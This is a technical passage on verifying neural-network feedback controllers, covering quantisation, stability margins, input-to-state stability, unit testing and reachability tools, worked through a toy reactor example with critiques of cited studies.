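Suppose the small loop's command is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.1. It is then zero whenever 0.7|x| is below 0.05, which means |x| is below about 0.071. In that range, the plant runs without control and the deviation grows by 20% per step. For example, the state goes from 0.05 to 0.06 and then to 0.072, where the controller applies a command of −0.1 and sends it to −0.014. The deviation then grows again on the negative side.

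Rounding changes the command by at most 0.05, so in the inner zone

|x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.05.

The right-hand side is smaller than |x| whenever |x| exceeds 0.1. At larger distances from the origin, |x⁺| is at most 1.2|x| − 0.45, which is smaller than |x| as long as |x| is below 2.25. Every trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 2 therefore settles within |x| ≤ 0.1, which corresponds to 1 °C in the reactor. The system is practically stable but not asymptotically stable.

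With the rounded command, the reactor's required decay of 5% per step holds only from 20 °C down to about 0.7 °C, so the engineers would have to amend the requirement or use finer steps. In general, steps of size q give a guaranteed band of |x| ≤ q. An 8-bit converter that divides the range from −0.5 to 0.5 into 255 steps reduces the band to 0.04 °C.

### The neighbourhood of the equilibrium

Even with an exact controller, the decrease condition is hardest to check near the equilibrium. With V = x², each step of the small loop lowers V by 0.75x², which is 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ at x = 0.0001. Rounding errors, tolerances and the slack in a verifier's bounds may not shrink this quickly, so they can exceed the decrease when x is close enough to zero. Many of the proofs described earlier, including those of Ledesma Martin and Pauli, therefore leave out a small neighbourhood around the equilibrium.

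Inside the excluded neighbourhood, the loop could have a second equilibrium, oscillate or drift outwards without contradicting the proof. For example, a proof that leaves out |x| ≤ 0.08 succeeds for both the exact controller and the quantised one, although only the exact controller brings the state to zero.

In discrete time, a trajectory can also jump out of the neighbourhood in one step, so a proof of practical stability has to bound the jump. If each step multiplies the state's distance from the equilibrium by at most c, a trajectory that leaves the ball of radius r lands within the ball of radius cr. It then stays in any sublevel set of V that contains the larger ball, as long as V falls everywhere in that set outside the smaller ball. For the quantised loop, c is 1.2 near zero, so excluding |x| ≤ 0.08 gives a band of |x| ≤ 0.096.

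Linearisation can supply the missing proof near the origin. With the exact controller, the small loop follows x⁺ = 0.5x throughout its inner zone, so V falls there however small x is. A verifier then only has to check the rest of the region, from 0.714 to 2, where V falls by at least 0.38 per step. Together, the two parts prove asymptotic stability.

For a smooth continuous-time loop, the linear part is only an approximation. Write the equations as dx/dt = Ax + g(x), where the remainder satisfies ‖g(x)‖ ≤ C‖x‖² near the equilibrium. If A is stable, solve AᵀP + PA = −I and take V = xᵀPx. Then

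dV/dt = −‖x‖² + 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ −‖x‖²(1 − 2C‖P‖‖x‖),

which is negative for every non-zero x with ‖x‖ below 1/(2C‖P‖). The constant C has to be a proven bound on the curvature, not the largest value found at sampled points. A ReLU network has kinks instead of curvature. If the plant is linear, the linearisation is exact up to the nearest kink, but if a kink passes through the equilibrium, no single matrix A describes the loop there.

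The two parts of the proof also have to fit together. If a neural V covers the outer region and xᵀPx the inner one, the engineer must show that trajectories from outside reach a sublevel set of xᵀPx on which the linearisation argument holds. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos avoid this by using one function for both:

V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx,

where φ is a network with one hidden layer. Near zero, the squared term is approximately (dᵀx)², where d is the gradient of φ at zero. They set P = αP₁ − ddᵀ, where P₁ solves the Lyapunov equation above and α is large enough to keep P positive definite. The ddᵀ terms cancel, so close to the equilibrium V is approximately αxᵀP₁x and falls at a rate of about α‖x‖² whatever the network has learned.

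Bounds on the curvature of the plant and the network give the radius of a ball in which V provably decreases. dReal checks the states outside the ball, so the proof of asymptotic stability has no gap between the two regions. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos tested the method with a radius of 10⁻⁴ on two systems, each with two state variables and no neural controller.

### From differential equations to time steps

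Proving that a simulator's time-stepped model is stable does not prove that the differential equation it approximates is stable. Suppose the reactor obeys dx/dt = 0.2x + u, with time in units of ten seconds. *Euler's method* assumes that the rate of change stays constant during a step of length h, so the state after one step is x⁺ = x + h(0.2x + u). With h = 1, this gives x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the small loop's plant. If the controller holds its command for the whole step, the exact solution is x⁺ = 1.221x + 1.107u.

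The difference is harmless if the controller updates its command every ten seconds. From |x| = 2, the differential equation gives a next deviation of 1.889, while the time-stepped model gives 1.9. But if the controller updates only every 30 seconds, the time-stepped model multiplies a small deviation by −0.82 from one update to the next, so the model is stable and a Lyapunov proof for it would succeed. The differential equation multiplies the deviation by −1.055, so the real reactor would oscillate with growing amplitude.

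Euler's method is off by 0.021 in the growth factor over ten seconds. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which combines four evaluations of the equation per step, reduces this error to at most 0.000003. In one step of length h, the theoretical error of Euler's method is h²/2 times the second derivative of the solution at some moment during the step. Ordinary simulators only estimate such errors, because the exact solution is unknown.

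*Validated integration* turns the estimate into a proof. Start the reactor at x = 2 with the command held at −0.5, and guess that x stays between 1.8 and 2 for the next ten seconds. If so, its rate of change is between −0.14 and −0.1, which keeps x between 1.86 and 2. This is inside the guessed range, and a standard theorem then guarantees that the guess was correct. The second derivative is 0.2 times the rate of change, so it lies between −0.028 and −0.02. Adding half of it to Euler's result of 1.9 gives

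1.886 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 1.89.

The exact value is 1.8893. The calculation also bounds the state between the two samples, which a discrete-time proof leaves out. Real programs start from a set of states, use more terms and round outwards. Their bounds tend to loosen as errors accumulate over many steps.

Engineers who already have a continuous-time proof can instead account for *sample-and-hold* control, in which the command stays fixed between measurements. During each interval, the state moves at most its top speed times the interval's length. The held command therefore differs from the continuous controller's command by at most that distance times the controller's maximum slope. If V still falls under any command error up to this size, the proof also covers the sampled controller.

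Harikishan (2024), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors*, first bounds all the states the loop can reach within a time limit, allowing for a chosen error in the controller's output. If the bounds contain no unsafe state, a second stage quantises the controller into fixed-point code whose error is guaranteed not to exceed the chosen one. Of 12 test problems, including pendulums, cruise control and an aircraft, 7 passed with an allowed error of 10⁻³ and 8 with 10⁻⁵. The proofs cover safety for a limited time and do not establish stability.

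Kim (2025), in *Practical Bounds of Dynamic System Simulator for Stability Verification*, proposes getting guarantees from a simulator by running it from finitely many starting states. The method suits simulators with jumps, such as those caused by friction. Kim assumes that the right-hand side of the differential equation differs between two states by at most L times their distance, plus a jump of at most M. Kim then proves that one Runge–Kutta step takes two states at distance d to states at most ad + b apart, where a depends on L and the step length, and b is proportional to M. If every state in a sublevel set of V is close enough to a simulated starting state, and V ends far enough below the set's threshold in every simulation, the set is forward invariant. The program then tries to shrink the set and repeats the test.

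Kim applied this to a pendulum with a linear controller near the upright position and a neural one wherever the linear command would exceed the torque limit. The program started with a set of angles up to 10 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second, and shrank it over 14 rounds. It used 2.25 million samples and took about eight minutes on a small graphics computer.

Jumps limit how far the set can shrink. In a one-dimensional example, increasing the number of samples from 500 to 5,000 reduced the final threshold on V from 1.28 to 0.04. More samples could not reduce it further, because b does not depend on the number of samples.

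The pendulum result is not a strict proof, even for the simulator. Each test consisted of 30 simulation steps of 0.01 seconds, but Kim calculated a and b for a single step of 0.3 seconds, which gives smaller values than combining the bounds for 30 short steps. The rule for shrinking the set also shrinks it too far. In the one-dimensional example, it lowers the threshold from 10 to 9.3, but Kim's own bound on V justifies lowering it only to about 9.54. Finally, Kim assumes that the simulator is close enough to the true solution. An engineer would have to prove this with an integration error bound to extend the guarantee to the differential equation.

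## Margins for gain, delay and disturbance

Even a proof that accounts for every rounding error applies to only one set of equations. The decrease condition that Li and colleagues check with α,β-CROWN contains the plant, the controller and V, but no terms for a late measurement, a worn actuator or a gust. Control engineers therefore also want to know how much a loop can change before it becomes unstable, which classical control theory measures with *stability margins*.

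### Gain, phase and delay

Suppose we cut the small loop at the actuator and send a small sine wave into the plant. After passing through the plant and the controller, it arrives back at the cut as a sine wave of the same frequency, but with a different size and timing. If it came back exactly equal to the original, the closed loop would oscillate for ever. Margins measure how far the loop is from that point:

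- The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers often give it in decibels, where 6 dB is a factor of two.
- The *phase margin* is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that makes the loop unstable. It applies at the *crossover frequency*, where the returning wave is as large as the original.
- The *delay margin* is the extra time delay that makes the loop unstable.

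Near the operating point, multiplying the gain by g makes the small loop x⁺ = (1.2 − 0.7g)x, which is stable when g is between 0.29 and 3.14. At the crossover frequency, one cycle takes 10.1 steps, and the phase margin is 56 degrees. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the delay margin as the phase margin divided by the crossover frequency, taking the smallest value if there are several crossovers. Here that is 56/360 of 10.1 steps, or about 1.6 steps, so the reactor should tolerate a delay of one 10-second sample but not two.

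A direct calculation confirms this. With one sample of delay, the loop becomes

x at step k+1 = 1.2 × (x at step k) − 0.7 × (x at step k−1).

A solution proportional to zᵏ must satisfy z² − 1.2z + 0.7 = 0. Both roots have size 0.84, so deviations oscillate but die out. With two samples of delay, the equation is z³ − 1.2z² + 0.7 = 0. Its largest roots have size 1.06, so the oscillation grows by about 6% per step.

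None of this appears in the nominal Lyapunov proof, and choosing the controller that makes V fall fastest can even lead to the wrong choice. With a gain of 1.2 instead of 0.7, the model's state reaches zero in one step unless the input saturates, so V falls as fast as possible. But one sample of delay then makes the loop unstable, and deviations grow by about 10% per step.

*Adaptive Control* recommends a delay margin of at least one sampling period. Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, considers this too short for today's fast sampling and suggests about 10% of the time the system takes to reach a new set point. Sarhadi also gives 6 dB in each direction as a typical gain margin. The small loop exceeds this, with 9.9 dB upwards and 10.9 dB downwards.

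Engineers often take a positive phase margin as a sign of stability, but *Stabilization Learning* (2026) limits this shortcut to minimum-phase systems. Sarhadi's definition of minimum phase excludes unstable plants such as the reactor. For these plants, the engineer has to calculate the roots or apply the full Nyquist criterion.

Some classical designs have guaranteed margins. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses a continuous-time linear-quadratic regulator, which tolerates any gain factor above ½ and 60 degrees of phase lag at each actuator. The small loop also uses a linear-quadratic regulator, but in discrete time, where the guarantee is weaker. Its limits are a gain factor of 3.14 and 56 degrees of phase lag. A network that imitates a regulator has the same margins at the operating point only if it has the same slope there.

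### When gain and delay change together

Each margin applies to a loop in which nothing else has changed. The small loop tolerates either twice its normal gain or one sample of delay, but with both, deviations grow by 18% per step. One sample of delay reduces the largest permissible gain factor from 3.14 to 1.43.

The *disk margin* covers simultaneous changes. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, multiply the command by a complex factor, which changes its size and phase together. In the symmetric case, the factor is

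(1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α.

The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop remains stable under every such δ. For the small loop, it is 1.03, which covers a doubled gain combined with a 43-degree lag. A one-sample delay falls outside this range because its lag grows with frequency and reaches 180 degrees at the fastest oscillation the controller can sample.

Junnarkar and colleagues train a network to have a chosen disk margin. After each step of reinforcement learning, a program tries to certify the margin using integral quadratic constraints. If the program fails, it moves the weights to nearby values that it can certify. They tested the method on a cart carrying a flexible rod, but the proof used a simpler model with a rigid rod. The proof used a disk margin of 0.353, which guarantees at least 3 dB of gain margin and 20 degrees of phase margin.

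Ordinary networks earned a reward of about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000, compared with 2,250 for the network with the guaranteed margin and 1,500 for a linear controller with the same guarantee. The guarantee covers the flexible rod only if the effect of the flexing stays within the disk, which an engineer would have to check separately. The plant model in the proof also has no limit on force, although the simulation clips it at 20 newtons.

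### Measuring margins on a neural controller

A nonlinear controller has no single gain, so engineers estimate its margins in several ways.

**Linearising** replaces the network by its slope at an operating point. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) computes the slopes by automatic differentiation, which is also used to train networks, then finds the smallest delay that makes the linearised loop unstable. This takes little computation, so engineers can repeat it at many operating points, which they need to do because margins can vary a lot. *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* (2026) calculates margins throughout a descent for two classical controllers. The baseline controller met the 6 dB requirement at its actuators over most of the descent, but the margin for the fins was too low in one region and the margin for the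 steerable engine was too low in another. Under the worst case of the modelled uncertainties, the baseline controller's lowest actuator margin was close to 2 dB for almost the whole descent.

A linear margin applies only near the operating point. The reactor's margin of 0.29 means that the loop stays stable there even if the coolant valve loses up to 71% of its effect. But a valve with a fraction g of its normal effect can push by only 0.5g, so the region of attraction shrinks to |x| < 2.5g. The reactor can therefore recover from 170 °C only if the valve loses less than 20% of its effect.

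The linear delay margin is misleading too. Suppose a disturbance suddenly raises the reactor to 170 °C and the controller reacts one sample late. The temperature reaches 174 °C before cooling starts. It still returns to 150 °C, but it has exceeded the required limit. A sudden rise to 171 °C would make the reactor run away.

*Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations* (2019) illustrates the same problem. Linearisation gave a delay margin of 63.8 milliseconds, which applies mainly to hovering. In simulated flight with a delay of 36 milliseconds, the drone could no longer follow its path or hover at the end.

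**Injecting test signals** works on real hardware, even without a model. Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2025), in *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control…*, tested a neural controller that keeps a platform floating above magnetic coils. They applied sine waves of 0.5 mm or 0.5 degrees on one axis at a time, at frequencies from 0.1 to 25.6 hertz. The platform remained stable throughout, though the neural controller was slightly less robust overall than the manufacturer's controller it imitated. These measurements compare the closed-loop responses and do not give gain or phase margins.

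For a nonlinear controller, the result also depends on the size of the test signal. In the small loop, the controller has a gain of 0.7 for a sine wave in x with an amplitude below 0.714. At an amplitude of 2, clipping reduces the average gain to about 0.31, much closer to the 0.2 at which the plant becomes unstable. Hartmann and colleagues used a single amplitude, so their sweep could not show this effect.

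**Sweeping gain and delay in simulation** accounts for saturation and large movements, but covers only the situations and effects that the engineers simulate. Sarhadi compared several heading controllers for an underwater vehicle. The first test was a small turn with an ideal rudder. The second was a 20-degree turn with limits on the rudder's angle and speed, an oscillating mode that the designs had not included, a disturbance and sensor noise. A dash means Sarhadi did not run the test.

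| Controller | Gain margin, test 1 | Delay margin, test 1 | Gain margin, test 2 | Delay margin, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional-derivative | 69.6 dB | 0.22 s | unstable | unstable |
| The same with anti-windup | – | – | 3.5 dB | 0.19 s |
| Model-predictive | 7.5 dB | 1.96 s | 3.0 dB | 1.93 s |
| Model-predictive with rudder limits | – | – | 4.0 dB | 1.95 s |
| Neural, from reinforcement learning | 31.5 dB | 0.41 s | 18.0 dB | 0.41 s |

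The proportional-derivative controller, which reacts to the error and its rate of change, had a very large gain margin in the first test but failed the second. The neural controller was the only one with a gain margin above 6 dB in the second test, but it tolerated much less delay than the model-predictive controllers. It also overshot by 17% in the first test and took several days to tune.

Delay margins can differ sharply between controllers trained for the same task. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two learned walking policies for a four-legged robot, neither trained with delay. An extra delay of 20 milliseconds raised the first policy's average velocity error from 0.19 to 0.26, and the second's from 0.17 to 0.47. In one run on rough ground, the second tipped over after about five seconds. The second policy was slightly more accurate without delay, but its gait left all four feet off the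 ground about a quarter of the time.

Delay margins also depend on speed. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes delaying the camera image of a simulated model car by up to 300 milliseconds. At 0.15 metres per second, the car travels less than 5 cm in that time, so the results don't apply to faster driving. The delay was also constant, so it doesn't represent a wireless link whose delays come in bursts.

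In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) state that their method has no mathematical way to predict robustness. Before they let a network control mirrors at the LIGO observatory, they ran simulations with up to ten times the normal seismic noise, shifts of 20% in the plant's resonant frequencies, and artificial disturbances modelled on real ones. They also added delays of up to 50 control steps, or about 0.2 seconds.

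### Disturbances and input-to-state stability

A gust does not change the loop's gain or delay, but it keeps pushing the state away from equilibrium. *Input-to-state stability* limits how far it can push. With w for the disturbance and the equilibrium at zero, Schoellig and colleagues define it by

‖x after k steps‖ ≤ β(‖x at the start‖, k) + γ(largest ‖w‖ so far).

The function β goes to zero as k increases, so the effect of the starting state fades. The function γ is zero without a disturbance and grows with the disturbance's size. If w is always zero, the definition reduces to asymptotic stability.

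To prove input-to-state stability, engineers use a decrease condition with an extra term:

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −α(‖x‖) + σ(‖w‖),

where α and σ are zero at zero and increase from there, α without limit. V may rise while the state is small compared with the disturbance, but it must fall when the state is large. The condition has to hold for every permitted disturbance as well as every state, so a verifier may have to search over w too. For this check, Wei and colleagues bound the second and third derivatives of their networks, which gives tighter estimates than bounds on values or slopes alone.

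In the small loop, the plant becomes x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w. On |x| ≤ 2, the controller guarantees |x⁺| ≤ 0.95|x| + |w|. With V = |x|, this means

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −0.05|x| + |w|.

Applying the bound repeatedly gives |x| ≤ 0.95ᵏ|x₀| + 20|w|max after k steps, provided the state never leaves |x| ≤ 2. From the edge of that set, the next deviation can reach 1.9 + |w|, so the set is invariant only for |w| ≤ 0.1, or 1 °C per step. With a disturbance of exactly 0.1 in the same direction at every step, a reactor that starts at 170 °C stays there. With 0.11, the deviation grows to 2.01, then 2.022, and the reactor runs away.

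The reactor's requirement allows disturbances of up to 0.05, so the set is invariant with some margin. The bound above only shows that the temperature settles within 10 °C, but the requirement is 1.5 °C. The earlier calculation for the rounded command gives a tighter bound. The rounding error there was also at most 0.05, so the same steps show that the temperature settles within 1 °C.

Larger disturbances shrink the region from which the loop can recover. A constant disturbance w moves the hot boundary of the region of attraction from 2.5 to 2.5 − 5w. If w exceeds 0.357, the reactor runs away even from its operating point. The small loop is therefore input-to-state stable only for limited disturbances and starting states. Other controllers could tolerate a somewhat larger constant disturbance, but none could tolerate more than 0.5, the actuator's full force.

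*RoVerFly* (2025) argues that tracking errors stay bounded when a learned policy flies a quadrotor with a hanging load, provided that delays are bounded and the fast inner loop, which controls rotation, keeps a margin even when the motors saturate. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) limits the learned part of the command and uses a Lyapunov function to relate the permitted learning error and disturbance to the gain of a conventional controller. It derives an invariant neighbourhood that accounts for actuator saturation.

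### Problems that a small-signal test can miss

*Rate limits* restrict how quickly an actuator can move. Suppose the reactor's valve needs five steps to open fully, so the command can change by only 0.1 per step. Small deviations need only small changes in the command, so the linear margins stay the same. But if a disturbance suddenly raises the reactor to 170 °C with the valve at its normal setting, x goes from 2 to 2.3, 2.56 and 2.77 while the valve is still opening, and the reactor runs away.

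*Sensor lag* acts much like a delay. The reading from a thermometer in a thick metal sleeve moves only part of the way towards the true temperature at each step. If more than 83% of the error remains after each step (a time constant of about 55 seconds), the small loop becomes unstable even near its operating point. A proof that assumes perfect measurements does not account for this lag.

*Unmodelled modes* are vibrations or other fast dynamics missing from the plant's equations, such as the bending of a wing. A controller can excite them if its gain is high at their frequency. The learned controller in *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025) set a robot's joint torques 200 times per second, and the hardware vibrated too much to be usable. The vibration was no longer a problem when a linear approximation of the network adjusted the torques 40,000 times per second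 between evaluations of the network.

*Integrator windup* affects controllers with memory. Engineers often include the sum of past errors in a controller's output to remove a steady offset, such as the one a constant disturbance causes in the small loop. If the controller clips 0.7x + 0.2s instead of 0.7x, where s is the sum of past deviations, the loop is stable for small deviations. But when the reactor starts at 170 °C, s keeps growing while the valve is fully open. By the time the reactor has cooled to 150 °C, s is about 12, and the computed cooling is almost five times what the valve can deliver. Full cooling continues until the reactor is below 125 °C, which is too cold for the controller to recover. Freezing the sum whenever the valve is at its limit, a simple form of *anti-windup*, keeps the undershoot to 3.4 °C. A recurrent network can have the same problem if its memory stores past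 errors.

Switching between operating points or controllers can destabilise a loop even when each mode is stable on its own. Some modes may also have small margins. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) analyses a filter that changes an aircraft controller's commands to keep the state within limits. The baseline design had a phase margin of about 73 degrees with the filter inactive and 2.88 degrees with it active. The active mode could still tolerate a delay of 1.09 seconds because its crossover frequency was very low.

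### A certificate learned from flight data

Engineers who have only recordings of a system may want to derive a stability certificate from them. In *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Shen (2025) trains a network to find a function V from the tracking error e and its rate of change ė. The method guarantees that V is positive away from zero, and Shen presents the result as a certificate of input-to-state stability.

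The case study uses the altitude record of a Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) flight that suddenly lost height over Greenland in 2024. Shen describes the event as severe turbulence but also attributes the loss of altitude to a control system anomaly. For a window of normal flight, the program found

V = 0.2425e² − 0.0268eė + 0.4804ė², with dV/dt ≤ 4.8871.

It also found a function for the period leading up to the incident, with a limit of 2.3547. For the incident itself, training diverged and produced no certificate. Shen concludes that the aircraft was input-to-state stable during the normal window.

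That conclusion doesn't follow, because the condition tested is only dV/dt ≤ ε for some constant ε. It lacks the term −α(‖x‖), which would force V to fall when the error is large, so V could keep rising indefinitely. The program also chooses ε after training, as the smallest value that fits all the samples, so any function V with finite rates of change at the samples would pass. For example, the reactor would pass with its controller switched off. If it starts 0.1 °C from its set point, x² rises by at most 0.0012 per step over ten steps, although the temperature is running away.

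A smaller ε does not mean a more stable aircraft. Dividing V by ten also divides ε by ten, and the limit just before the incident was less than half the limit in normal flight.

Shen used only altitude data, sampled every 30 seconds, which is too slow to show the aircraft's pitching motion or the response of its control surfaces. Shen reports that no Lyapunov function could be found within 60 seconds of the descent becoming abnormal, but that interval contains only two or three samples.

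The certificate therefore shows how fast one function rose at the recorded points. It does not cover other states or future disturbances, or separate the autopilot's behaviour from the weather's effect on the aircraft. As Shen acknowledges, failing to find a Lyapunov function during the incident does not prove that the aircraft was unstable.

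## Unit and integration evidence during development

A Lyapunov proof covers a model of the plant and a network with known weights. Before anyone relies on the proof, engineers have to show that the parts they have built match its assumptions and work together. Control projects usually organise this work with the *V-model*, named for the shape of its diagram. Engineers work down the left arm, breaking the system's requirements into requirements for subsystems and then for single components, or *units*. They then work up the right arm, running unit tests on components, integration tests on connected components, and system tests on the finished product.

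For a neural controller, the unit is the trained network as it will run on the target processor, together with the code that scales its inputs and outputs. Integration means connecting this unit to the plant, first in simulation and later in hardware. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) divides verification research in a similar way, into methods that prove properties of the network's output and methods that prove properties of the plant's state, which depends on physics as well as on the network.

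### From a system requirement to a tolerance for the network

At 170 °C (x = 2), the exact controller and model of the reactor give a next deviation of 1.9. Suppose the true growth factor is 1.2 + δ, the valve's full effect falls short of 0.5 by s, an outside disturbance adds w, and the network's command is off by e. The next deviation is then at most 1.9 + 2δ + s + w + e, so the reactor stays within its permitted range if

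2δ + s + w + e ≤ 0.1.

The permitted disturbance of 0.05 uses half of this budget and leaves the rest for errors in the model, the valve and the network. The requirement to settle within 1.5 °C limits the network further. Near the operating point |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + w + e, so the deviation settles within 2(w + e), and keeping this at or below 0.15 requires e ≤ 0.025. A suitable unit requirement is therefore to keep the command within 0.025 of the clip formula. The required decay of 5% per step needs a separate check, because at 170 °C only the full command of 0.5 achieves it.

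Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, prove a tolerance of this kind. They work in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software in which every diagram has a precise mathematical meaning. In a model of a two-wheeled Segway robot, they replace one of the balancing controllers with a very small ReLU network and prove that the network's output never differs from the original controller's by more than 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1.

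The proof cuts the input range into 100 intervals. The original controller is monotonic, so within each interval its output lies between its values at the two ends. The network verifier Marabou shows that the network's output is less than 0.085 above the lower value and less than 0.085 below the higher one. A theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle then carries this result over to the software model. The method applies only to controllers without memory. *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) describes an earlier attempt with a model checker, which could handle the network only after Attala restricted it to discrete values.

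This doesn't prove that the robot stays upright, because the RoboChart model describes its software and not its motion. Whether 0.085 is small enough depends on the plant. It is too large for the reactor, because an error of 8.5% of the valve's range, plus the permitted disturbance, can raise the deviation from 2 to 2.035. If the error and the disturbance persist, the reactor runs away.

Engineers can avoid guessing a tolerance by deriving the unit requirement from a proof about the plant. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) does this for a car on a highway, using a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physics. The safety proof yields a formula for the acceptable commands in each state, and an invariant set that contains every state the car can reach. If the network satisfies the formula throughout that set, the car is safe for all time.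 For the reactor, the formula requires a command between −2.15x and −0.25x for every x from 0 to 2, and the mirror image for negative x. A verifier can check this on the network alone, and a successful check proves the 5% decay.

### Checks on the network alone

Several other unit checks look for mistakes that would invalidate the proof. One checks that the network's output stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the range the valve accepts. For the two-neuron network on |x| ≤ 2, interval arithmetic guarantees only that the output lies between −1.4 and 1.4, because it treats the neurons as independent. The engineer can tighten these bounds by splitting the input range into smaller intervals, or add a clip after the last layer, which keeps the output within the valve's limits for any weights.

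At the equilibrium, the controller's command must hold the plant where it is. Evaluating the compiled network once at that point checks this, and would have caught both faulty controllers that Li and colleagues found.

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a sensor error can change the command. The small network's slope never exceeds 0.7, so keeping the command error within 0.025 requires a thermometer accurate to about 0.35 °C, even if the network is perfect. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a bound of 1.4, twice the true value, because this method ignores the cancellation between the two neurons.

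Engineers also compare the compiled network with the trained one on the same inputs. If there are few enough possible inputs, they can test them all. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a complete sweep over discretised inputs, which compares each output with a known correct answer. A separate correction, the safety net, handles the inputs that the network gets wrong, and the record includes the number of inputs covered and the number of errors remaining. The reactor's 12-bit thermometer has 4,096 possible readings. At 10 microseconds each, a sweep of the controller takes about 40 milliseconds, but with four such sensors it would take about 90 years.

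The comparison should include invalid inputs. A failed sensor may produce the value "not a number" (NaN), for which every comparison is false. A compiled ReLU that returns its input only if the input is greater than zero will therefore return zero. If both neurons do this, the small network outputs +0.5 and heats the reactor as hard as the valve allows. Training libraries usually pass NaN on, so the fault would be obvious there but not in the compiled code.

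Execution time is fairly predictable, because a network does nearly the same arithmetic for every input. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports converting 40 small controllers to C and timing them on a 128 MHz microcontroller. Average times over 1,000 runs ranged from 10 to 259 microseconds, and the slowest used about 2.6% of a 10-millisecond control period. These averages don't establish a maximum time. If an interrupt delays one computation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, but at 100 commands per second the delay occurs about every 100 seconds. To prove a *worst-case execution time*, engineers have to analyse the compiled instructions and everything else that can occupy the processor.

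Developers also have to time the code around the network. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a drone's network took 93.4 microseconds to run, but the whole control loop, including preparing inputs and outputs, took 137.6 microseconds.

The unit's records should identify the training data, code, random seed and exact weights. Engineers can then reproduce the network and check whether its training data included states such as 170 °C.

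Conventional software testing also measures *coverage*, for example whether the tests exercise both outcomes of every decision in the code. Coverage is weak evidence about a network. The inputs x = 1 and x = −1 switch both ReLUs of the small network on and off, so two tests achieve full coverage whether or not the weights are good.

Suppose retraining lowers the small controller's gain from 0.7 to 0.15. The closed loop becomes x⁺ = 1.05x, so even a deviation of 0.1 °C grows until the reactor runs away. Of the checks so far, only those derived from the plant would reject this network. The command stays within its limits and is zero at zero deviation, the Lipschitz bound is lower than before, the compiled version agrees with the trained one, the timing hasn't changed, and the records are complete. A Lipschitz bound only prevents the controller from reacting too strongly, and stabilizing an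 unstable plant also requires a minimum reaction.

### Reachability analysis

Integration starts with the closed-loop certificate, which engineers recheck using the exported weights and the scaling code. *Reachability analysis* adds timing information by computing a set that contains every state the loop can be in at a given moment.

NNV's *Neural Network Control Systems*, a guide to one of the programs for this, lists what the user must supply: the plant's equations, the network, the control period, a set of starting states, the number of control steps and a safety condition. At each step, the program bounds the network's commands over the current set of states, then encloses the plant's motion until the next sample. The guide's cruise-control example runs for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, so its result covers five seconds.

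For the small loop we can do this by hand, because a larger starting deviation always gives a larger next deviation. The set |x| ≤ 2 becomes |x| ≤ 1.9, then |x| ≤ 1.78, and after 14 steps it lies within |x| ≤ 0.01. This proves that the reactor gets within 0.1 °C of its set point in 140 seconds from any permitted temperature. The operators wanted this within three minutes, which the 5% decay rate was too conservative to prove.

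For most plants the program can only compute sets that are somewhat too large, and the excess can build up. If it bounded the reactor and the controller separately, an interval of width d near the operating point would become 1.2d + 0.7d = 1.9d wide after one step, although the true width halves. Good tools reduce the excess by tracking how the command depends on the state, or by splitting the starting set.

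Reachability analysis also differs from a stability proof because it covers only a fixed period. With its controller switched off, a reactor that starts within 1 °C of its set point stays within 3 °C for 60 seconds, so it would pass a one-minute check, but ten seconds later it can be 3.6 °C away. Engineers can combine the two methods by using reachability analysis to show that every trajectory enters a certified sublevel set before the time limit, and the stability proof to show that it then converges.

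### What the tools can do in 2026

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on networks alone, while a category of another competition, ARCH-COMP, covers networks that control a plant (*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, 2026). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, for four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table shows a selection, with the number of state variables in brackets. A dash means the tool has no reported result.

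| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6), 5 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum (2), 1 s | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | violated | proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller (4), 1 s | unknown | proved, 67 s | – | proved, 825 s |
| Airplane (12), 2 s | violated | violated | – | violated |
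| Robot navigation, standard training (4), 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training (4), 6 s | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor (12), 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking (4), 40 s | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Cart-pole (4), 10 s | proved for a smaller starting set | unknown | – | – |

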